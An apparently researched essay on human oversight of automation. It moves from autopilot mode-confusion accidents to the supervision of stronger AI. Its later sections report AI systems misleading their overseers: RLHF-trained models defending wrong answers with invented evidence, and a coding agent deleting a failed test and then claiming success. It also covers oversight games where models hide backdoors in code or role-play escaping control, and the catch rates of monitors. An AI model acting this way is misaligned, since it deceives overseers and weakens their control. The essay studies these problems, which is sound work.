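When the researchers cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to realize it, even though they were looking directly at the display where the indications had disappeared. So the pilots' difficulties came partly from failing to notice changes, as well as from gaps in knowledge. Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without switching on a mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

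Other research suggests that pilots often miss mode changes even when the aircraft displays them. Boeing researchers cited by Rosenkrans found that pilots missed 30% to 40% of changes, even though a green box appeared around each new mode. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

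In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a later summary of their research, Woods and Sarter (1998) explain that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the problem when the aircraft behaves oddly, for example by flying past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they may have little time to correct it.

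All of these conditions can arise when the automation is no better than the pilot at flying. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied could all have flown the manoeuvres themselves.

### Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in the dark. The crew had planned a different approach and had little time to prepare for this one, which required a 3.3-degree descent. The autopilot could hold either an angle or a rate of descent. The crew set both with the same knob and switched between them with a button. They apparently entered the digits for 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in rate mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree slope descends at less than 900 feet per minute.

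About a minute later, the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French accident report, as quoted by Rosenkrans, attributes the rapid descent to a crew who commanded it unintentionally, believing they had selected a different mode. The investigators thought this was the most likely explanation, but could not rule out a fault in the control panel. They also found that both pilots were new to the A320 and had not checked each other's actions properly. The aircraft had no system to warn them that they were about to hit the ground.

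On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was landing by hand at Nagoya and, at about 1,000 feet, accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb. The engines gained power and the aircraft began to rise above its descent path. The captain noticed, named the mode aloud and told the first officer to disengage it, but it stayed on.

The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the landing. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and trimmed the tail to raise the nose. The column moved one part of the tail and the autopilot moved another, so the two worked against each other. Pushing hard on the column did not override the autopilot in this mode on this aircraft, though the crew seem to have thought it would. They also had no direct alert that the tail was moving towards its limit.

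They disconnected the autopilot after about 30 seconds, but the tail stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling applied full power, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, could not get the nose down and tried to climb away. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

Japanese investigators found that the crew did not understand the mode or how to override it, and that the captain took over too late. They also criticized Airbus for its unclear manual and for not acting more firmly after similar incidents. Airbus had offered a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed firmly on the column, but the airline had not yet installed it.

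Mode confusion was only part of what happened at Nagoya. The captain knew which mode the aircraft was in, but the crew didn't know how to get out of it or how much the autopilot was opposing them.

In the third accident, the automation did nothing when the crew expected it to act. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, selected a mode intended for changing altitude. The crew had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle.

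This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it left the throttles where they were. The pilot believed it would still keep the aircraft at its target speed of 137 knots, as it would have in many other modes. With the engines idling, the aircraft slowed to 103 knots and sank below its path. The crew tried to climb away when they were less than 100 feet up, and the tail hit a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

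The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, failing to monitor their speed and waiting too long to abandon the landing. It found that the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained well enough, contributed to the accident, as did fatigue, poor communication and weak supervision by the instructor. The speed was displayed in front of both pilots, so the accident involved a loss of attention as well as opaque automation.

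In all three accidents the automation appears to have worked as designed, and a competent crew could have flown the approach by hand. These crews got into trouble because the automation could control the aircraft and they misunderstood how it would do so.

### Silent help that runs out

An autopilot can also mislead a crew who know which mode it is in. If something slowly goes wrong with the aircraft, the autopilot corrects for it, and the flight feels normal until the autopilot can no longer compensate.

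On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine lost power. The remaining engines pushed the nose to the right. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further to the left, but it could not move the rudder, which would normally correct this. The crew were busy with the engine and the falling airspeed, and the captain did not apply the rudder.

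When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, its correction stopped. The aircraft rolled to the right and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes, much of it through cloud. At first the crew thought the instruments showing this were faulty. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed the badly damaged aircraft at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

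The NTSB's main finding was that the captain had been preoccupied with the engine and had not monitored the flight instruments. It added that the captain had relied too much on the autopilot. Anyone who looked could have seen that the control wheel had turned.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, used this accident in *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990) to argue that people were wrong to blame too much automation. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had given the controls to the first officer instead. A human pilot who had to turn the wheel further and further left to fly straight would probably have mentioned it. The autopilot compensated well enough to hide the fault but gave the crew no such updates. Norman concluded that designers should give people continual, natural feedback, and that removing automation was not the only remedy.

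Feedback matters more as automation becomes more capable. Suppose ice is building up on one wing, and keeping the aircraft level takes one more degree of control wheel every minute. An autopilot that can apply 10 degrees disengages after 10 minutes, and the pilot suddenly has to supply all 10. One that can apply 20 degrees disengages after 20 minutes and leaves the pilot with twice the correction to make, much as a strong chess engine can leave its weaker partner in a position that only the engine could play. Without an alert, the more capable autopilot is therefore more dangerous. But if both autopilots alert the crew at five degrees, the more capable one is safer, because the pilot has 15 minutes to prepare instead of five.

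Researchers often cite American Eagle Flight 4184 as another case of silent compensation, though it fits less well. On 31 October 1994, the ATR 72 turboprop was circling on autopilot in freezing drizzle, waiting to land at Chicago. Ice formed on the wings behind the inflatable strips meant to break it off. As the aircraft descended and the crew retracted the flaps, the airflow over the ice pulled the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, hard to one side. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled over. It crashed less than half a minute later, killing all 68 people on board.

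The final change was abrupt, so a display of the autopilot's effort might not have given the crew much warning. Taking the controls as fast as the quickest drivers in takeover experiments would not have helped, because the aircraft was already out of control. The NTSB mostly blamed the ice and the failure of the manufacturer and the French and US regulators to deal with a danger that earlier incidents had revealed. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later told ATR crews not to use the autopilot in severe icing, because it can mask changes in handling that they would otherwise feel through the controls.

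The FAA has since adopted part of Norman's remedy. Its guidance to manufacturers, which Rosenkrans describes, suggests an audible alert when an autopilot has to hold a sustained correction or approaches the limit of what it can correct. The alert, which some specialists call "bark before bite", gives the pilot a chance to take over before the autopilot disconnects by itself.

Norman's argument is persuasive for China Airlines 006, but more feedback does not always help. Pilots already miss many of the mode changes shown on their displays, and manufacturers have warned that modern technology can present more information than a crew can use. An alert about a growing fault is likely to be more useful than another small label, because it arrives when the crew need to act and points them to the problem.

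### How often crews lose track

Mode confusion is fairly common and usually harmless. Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, surveyed 145 volunteer pilots, 81% of whom flew the Boeing 737. The pilots reported an average of two episodes of mode confusion in the previous year, though a third reported none. When asked about consequences, they most often said the flight had not been affected. For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, two episodes would be one every 150 flights.

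*Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and found about three automation surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or height. De Boer and Hurts attribute the surprises to complicated systems and displays rather than to errors in pilots' thinking. Both surveys found more problems among less experienced pilots. Both also relied on memory, so they could not capture confusion that pilots never noticed.

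Both the pilot and the design can be to blame for an automation surprise. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 surprises that US airline crews had reported to a confidential safety database in 2012. Pilots' actions had set off 66% of the surprises for which the researchers could identify a cause. But in about half of those pilot-triggered cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. They may have pressed the wrong button because a late change of route left them little time to reprogram a complicated system.

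More than half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, when crews are busiest. Pilots were usually the first to notice, but controllers noticed first in 63% of the cases where the aircraft strayed sideways off course. In 55% of the cases with enough detail to tell, crews used some level of automation to recover, so going back to manual flying was not always necessary.

The most thorough official study is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a working group from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and research organizations. The group examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 pilot reports and data from 9,155 ordinary flights with a trained observer on board. Pilots had selected the wrong mode in 27% of the accidents. In more than half, investigators considered the pilots out of the control loop and not ready to take over. Over 60% of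 the accidents involved errors in manual flying, some of them just after the automation had disconnected.

Many airlines had responded to mode confusion by telling pilots to call out every mode change. The group's analysis of the ordinary flights suggests that callouts are not enough. Crews who followed the procedure could still be confused, while those who avoided trouble had usually worked out beforehand what a mode would do. Some airlines thought their focus on naming modes had left pilots paying too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

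These problems persist. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reported on a NASA safety newsletter in which the most common crew errors, including errors of mode awareness, were the same as in the past. Informa Markets' *A systematic failure* describes a 2019 crash that began like the one at Nagoya. The first officer of an Atlas Air Boeing 767 cargo flight brushed against the go-around switch. The NTSB concluded that the sudden acceleration disoriented the first officer, who pushed the nose down and flew the aircraft into a bay in Texas. In 2021, the FAA warned other crews that they could trigger go-around mode by accident.

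### Safer flying and a skewed record

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group concluded that automation had contributed significantly to safety, which someone who read only accident reports might miss. By 2013, commercial flying was safer than it had ever been. Automation had reduced pilots' workload and kept aircraft on more precise paths. Automatic terrain warnings, which the aircraft at Strasbourg lacked, had greatly reduced the risk of flying into the ground. When a US Airways flight lost both engines in 2009, an automatic limit on the wings' angle to the oncoming air helped the captain ditch safely on the Hudson River.

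Training, engines, procedures and air traffic control improved over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from automation. But the gain is large enough that a few accidents of a new kind would not cancel it.

Accidents are also a biased sample of what happens when people and automation work together. Investigators study flights on which every safeguard failed and rarely examine those on which an autopilot corrected a pilot's mistake or a pilot caught a mode error in time. The working group chose its 26 accidents because they were relevant to managing the flight path, and it warned that its percentages do not show how often these problems occur in normal flying.

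The figure of 27% therefore does not reveal how dangerous it is to select the wrong mode. That depends on how often pilots do so without having an accident. If they did it on 27% of ordinary flights too, there would be no association with accidents at all. If they did it on 1%, flights with the error would be about 37 times as likely to end in one of these accidents:

(0.27 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (0.73 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 37

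Even then, rushed approaches might explain part of the association by causing both mode errors and other mistakes. Observers on ordinary flights can provide the missing comparison, but they may overlook errors that investigators would find after months of studying the recordings.

Accident reports are much better at showing how something can go wrong than how often it does. The Nagoya accident shows that a crew and an autopilot can make opposing control inputs until the aircraft stalls. A designer can conclude from this that a firm push on the column should disconnect the autopilot, even without knowing how often such conflicts happen.

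### From autopilots to more capable AI

These systems could hold a course more precisely and for longer than a person, but they were no better than people at judging where an aircraft should go. At Strasbourg and Nagoya, the automation steered toward a target that any pilot who knew it could see was wrong. The accidents are evidence about opacity, authority and, in some cases, inattention. Greater skill matters mainly where it lets a system compensate for longer, as with the two autopilots.

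The same dangers can arise with far more capable AI. A programmer makes the same kind of mistake as the Strasbourg crew if they believe a coding agent will ask before it deletes files when it is in a mode that lets it delete them without asking. If the agent keeps a failing service running through repeated workarounds that it never mentions, the programmer may face a much worse problem when the agent can no longer keep the service running.

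Formal checking should work well for an agent's permissions, because engineers can list them and define what each one allows. It would be much harder to apply to the agent's decisions, since a neural network has no short list of modes to compare with what the user expects.

The accidents also provide little guidance on what an overseer should do when an AI's action looks wrong. A pilot who did not understand what the automation was doing was usually right to switch it off and fly by hand. When an AI has better judgement than its overseer, a surprising action could be a mistake or a response to something the overseer missed.

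## Judging AI work that is beyond the judge

People often ask an AI to write a program or review a contract because they lack the skill or time to do it themselves. They therefore cannot take over the work as a pilot can take over from an autopilot, but they still have to decide whether to accept the result.

A person can judge the work of a more capable computer when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Bainbridge thought that a person had no adequate basis for judging a computer that made better decisions than they did, but that is too pessimistic for such tasks. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, yet a person can check any solution, whether from a beginner or a superhuman program, just by confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

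Nobody can check a ten-year plan for a company this way, because no list of conditions guarantees that the plan is good. Its results take years to appear and depend partly on what competitors do, and nobody finds out how a different plan would have turned out. The judge has to go by whether the plan seems sensible, and a plan better than any the judge could devise may seem less sensible than a familiar one.

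Programs fall somewhere in between. A person can run one on a few inputs and see whether the outputs are right, but it may still fail on inputs they did not try. (Computers can check every step of a suitably written mathematical proof, but few other kinds of work allow this.)

Even easy checks take time. Someone who needs three minutes to check a sudoku can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so if an AI fills in 10,000 a day, most will go unchecked. This person could check any one of the sudokus, but there are too many. The person judging the company plan has only one plan to judge but can't follow it well enough, and a whole year to study it would help little.

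### Rewarding what looks right

Poor judgements do more harm when developers use them to train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate some of a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

If the model is right with probability *c*, and the judges approve a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, then

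approval rate = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

Suppose the model is right half the time, and the judges approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. It could raise this to 70% by being right 75% of the time, or by getting the judges to approve 60% of its wrong answers without becoming more accurate. Training rewards both changes equally, so the model may learn whichever is easier, even without any intention to mislead. If the judges never made mistakes, the model could raise its approval rate only by being right more often.

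Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that an overseer who can judge a stronger system accurately can also give feedback that improves it.

### More persuasive but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes models more misleading when nobody asks them to mislead. The study used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which were small even then.

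For the reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or very roughly 3,700 words. The judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming test, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. Each test used 250 questions. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

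In the reading test, Wen and colleagues tried ratings from two sources. One was people who had judged arguments of the same kind without a time limit. The other was Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

| | Reading, ratings of similar arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
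| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first column, the judges ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

After RLHF, the reading model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. It also wrote code that was harder to read, which is the opposite of the goal of training for legible answers.

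The programming result is less surprising than it looks. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in a set that averaged 34. This crude reward predicted the judges' verdicts (r = 0.59) better than the program's actual correctness did (r = 0.49). The reading results are stronger evidence because their reward came from real people's ratings.

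Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had been almost perfect at detecting a model with deliberately planted flaws. It did no better than chance at detecting these misleading answers.

These results did not require a superhuman AI. The reading questions were within human ability, since people without a time limit had established the right answers. But the judges had only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of such a passage. The experiment shows that training can make a model better at persuading hurried judges, but it doesn't show how well the same judges would have done with an hour.

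Coding agents in 2026 also sometimes exaggerate their success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Training on human approval could encourage this, but so could training to pass automated checks, and figures from everyday use cannot separate the two causes.

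### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

If AI systems keep improving, their overseers may fall further behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much this matters by adapting the rating system used in chess. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to prevent something and the other, Houdini, tries to get away with it. Every model played both roles and received a separate rating for each. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

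*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins 24% of the time, and at 400 points only 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating, usually taken from Chatbot Arena. They assumed that a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. They first checked this with a simple counting game where players take turns adding to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. The ratings levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy.

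The slope of the line determines how quickly oversight deteriorates. Suppose the Guard and Houdini start evenly matched, and Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If each general point adds a full point to Houdini's rating in the game, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. If each adds half a point, the chance falls to 24%. If general ability makes no difference in the game, the chance stays at 50%.

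The four main games had quite different slopes.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of a stronger Houdini | Effect of a stronger Guard | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer | Houdini does better | Guard does better, with a steeper slope | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Little change | Guard does better | 51.7% |
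| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that Houdini has hidden in a program | Houdini does much better | Guard does slightly better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Little change | Guard does better | 9.4% |

The success rates in the last column are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps in strength make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

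Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and the game favours the Guard by 400 points when the two models are equally able. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger then works 50% of the time in a single step. With two equal steps, each works 76% of the time, so both work 58% of the time. With three, all of them work 56% of the time. If the game favours neither side, a single step works 9% of the time and two steps work 6% of the time. Nesting is useful only if overseers start with a considerable advantage.

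Backdoor Code seems to be a less clear case of superior skill defeating an overseer than it first appears. Stronger models were more likely to hide a fault that worked, but the Guard was at least as good at spotting their working faults as those of weaker models. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. The 10% figure therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to systems stronger than any the researchers tested.

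The success rates are best read as illustrations. Chatbot Arena scores reflect what people like as well as what models can do, and nobody knows whether the linear trends continue for much stronger systems. The calculation for nested oversight treats each step as an independent game and assumes that a model is trustworthy once a weaker one has successfully overseen it. In Debate, two capable debaters might work together to fool the judge instead of exposing each other's errors. In Wargames, the models only talk about an escape, which is very different from carrying one out, and another language model narrates the story and decides who wins.

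No people took part. A human overseer's rating would stay roughly the same while the systems improved, so the result would depend mostly on how much extra ability helps Houdini. The nearly flat lines for Debate and Wargames are encouraging because they suggest it helps little in those games.

### People judging with AI help

An AI can also help people judge. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time, and the AI was right 68.9% of the time.

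The researchers first tried to combine human and AI answers without letting people see the AI's. A program used the AI's answer when the AI was confident and otherwise considered the human one. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 points better than the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have reached about 78%. The program could not find those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

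Xu and colleagues then gave people help with 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, showing them the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. The difference between people with help and the AI alone is less than one of the 122 questions in the final test.

People improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where they were wrong. So the help mostly led people to adopt correct suggestions and did little for their ability to catch mistakes. That is useful to someone who wants an answer, but less useful to an overseer, who is needed mainly when the AI is wrong.

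In another version, the AI split each question into parts, answered them, asked people about the parts it was unsure of, and combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, though each gain was measured on about 30 questions or fewer. The method failed on all three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect the AI broke down the content of a conversation, when the person needed to consider whether someone in it was lying.

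The form of the help evidently matters. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jain and colleagues in which people and AI checked facts better together than either did alone. In that study, simply showing people the model's output was often ineffective, and well-designed help worked better. Engels and colleagues also cite debate experiments in which hearing from a stronger AI made the judge more accurate.

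These results have more to do with a gap in ability than Wen and colleagues' do, since many of the questions were too hard for the participants. On Humanity's Last Exam, the participants' majority vote was right only 12.5% of the time. But the AI scored only 19.3%, so it was hardly superhuman. The participants were also not specialists, and a chemist might easily catch a chemistry mistake that they missed.

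### What people do when a coding agent asks permission

In everyday use, people often miss problems they could easily have understood. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

This does not prove that they were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in a permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

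In auto mode, a separate AI checks each action and blocks those that seem dangerous. It blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their judgement to the automatic check would have raised the rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve everything does not work, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants independent confirmation of a separate finding by Anthropic, that auto mode stopped every attempt to hijack Anthropic's newest models with hidden instructions.

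Users were more critical of Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans come up less often than commands and leave more room for disagreement, so people may have paid more attention to them or found more to object to.

Experienced users seem less likely than beginners to check each step of an AI agent's work, and more likely to watch for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

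This may be a sensible use of their time. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people who step in only when something looks wrong will miss mistakes that look right. People also check less when the work is more complicated. Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some kind of human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex ones.

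*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* puts much of the blame on developers, who tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no way to do it well.

### Too much to read

Agents also produce more than people have time to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with the company's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and the whole week if the output doubled again.

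Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that, in the same study, waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The share of sessions that employees used to manage agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become a bottleneck for the same reason. If a program takes four days to write and one to review, an AI that writes it instantly makes the whole job only five times faster. Any further gain has to come from faster review, so there is constant pressure to review less carefully.

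In September 2026, Anthropic called for AI developers to measure and publish how well they can oversee their agents and intervene in what those agents do, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how companies divide up their computing power. Its proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own position, and the company plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that one reason for the oversight measure is that agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents. Counting the actions someone has reviewed would not be enough, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment saw every command and still approved most of the dangerous ones.

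When the problem is the amount of work to review, checking a random sample can help a great deal. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a program and ten of them are harmful. If a reviewer who can recognise a harmful change carefully reads 100 changes chosen at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one harmful change, which is enough to show that the agent needs closer attention.

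Suppose the changes are so difficult that the reviewer recognises a harmful one only 10% of the time. Reading the same 100 changes then gives about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one, and the reviewer would have to read all 1,000 to get back to 65%. These figures assume the reviewer misses harmful changes at random. If all ten harmful changes depend on something the reviewer does not understand, reading every change may reveal none of them.

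## When human decisions lower the result of a stronger AI

A reviewer who misses a fault doesn't make the AI's work worse, but people who can change its decisions may replace good ones with bad ones. Whether they help or harm depends on which cases they take over.

Let *A* be the share of all cases the AI would get right alone, and *r* the share the person takes over. In those particular cases, the person is right with probability *h* and the AI would have been right with probability *a*. Then

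team accuracy = *A* + *r*(*h* − *a*)

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of all cases, but a doctor decides 20% of the cases in its place and gets 70% of those right. If the AI would have been right in 90% of the doctor's cases, the team's accuracy is 0.90 + 0.20(0.70 − 0.90) = 86%. If the AI would have been right in only 50% of them, the team's accuracy is 0.90 + 0.20(0.70 − 0.50) = 94%.

The doctor is equally accurate in both examples, but in the second one takes over the cases that the AI is more likely to get wrong. This is difficult. The AI gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and the doctor must have taken over all 10 to reach 94%. The doctor has to take over six of them just to match the AI working alone.

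Suppose a better AI is right 99% of the time. The doctor again takes over 20 cases in 100, including the only one the AI would get wrong. The AI would have been right in 19 of those 20, or 95%, while the doctor is right in 70%, so the team's accuracy is 0.99 + 0.20(0.70 − 0.95), which is 94% again. The doctor, who raised the first AI's result by four points, lowers this one's by five. This loss does come from the AI's greater skill, because its mistakes are now too rare to justify having the doctor decide a fifth of the cases.

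In these examples, the doctor decides each case afresh and may reach the same answer as the AI. The test is stricter when overriding means reversing a yes-or-no answer. The person is then right only when the AI is wrong, so overriding helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Someone who reversed a random 20% of the first AI's answers would lower the accuracy of the final answers from 90% to 74%.

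### What happens on average

In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the human and the AI working alone.

When people were better than the AI, human-AI teams outscored people working alone by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, teams scored an average of 0.54 below it. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the losses mostly reflect how people used the AI's advice.

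One experiment in the review shows both patterns. The researchers had people from the same pool judge hotel reviews, satellite images and pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so for every 100 reviews, they got at least four wrong that the AI had got right. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help, so for every 100 pictures, they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes.

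Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but their review cannot establish it, because tasks that people do well may differ from other tasks in many ways. For example, people and AI may make more similar mistakes with hotel reviews than with birds.

Teams lost an average of 0.27 when they chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. When people and AI create something together, they can each do the parts they are good at. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments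 assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, found a similar pattern in 420 papers. Human-AI teams scored 0.53 above people working alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, teams scored 0.35 below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the experiments are almost all different. Teams did better when people and AI divided the work. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the AI systems in it are probably well behind the best ones of late 2026.

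### Conversation and one-way advice

In most of the experiments in the 2024 review, people received an answer from an AI and then made a decision. People now often question an AI, correct it and ask it to try again, which may produce better results.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, they estimate that talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and talking to Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

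People improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. A person might break a physics problem into steps the AI can solve, or notice a mistake and ask about it.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an experiment that a team led by Gagan Bansal had published in 2021. The 1,621 participants worked either alone or with an AI whose advice and explanations they could read but not reply to. People with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They still did better overall, almost entirely because they followed the AI when it was right. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they would have made by always choosing the better answer.

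This contrast suggests that conversation helps but does not prove it, because the two experiments used different people, questions and AI systems. A proper test would need to give everyone the same questions and the same AI, but randomly assign some people to a version that cannot reply. Both language models are also far weaker than current ones, and a person can add little to a model that gets 99% of such questions right.

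Some people worked with the AI much better than others, and those who performed best alone did not always perform best with it. People whose prompts took account of what the AI knew and could do got better answers. People may be able to learn this skill, though Riedl and Weidmann did not test whether training improves it.

People sometimes overrode GPT-4o's correct advice even when they could converse with it. On about 9% of questions, they went from a right answer when working alone to a wrong one when using GPT-4o, and in most of these cases the AI's advice had been correct.

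### Better systems that break expectations

People often learn from experience when to trust an AI, and an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the AI's predictions for these patients and makes errors that the old version would have prevented.

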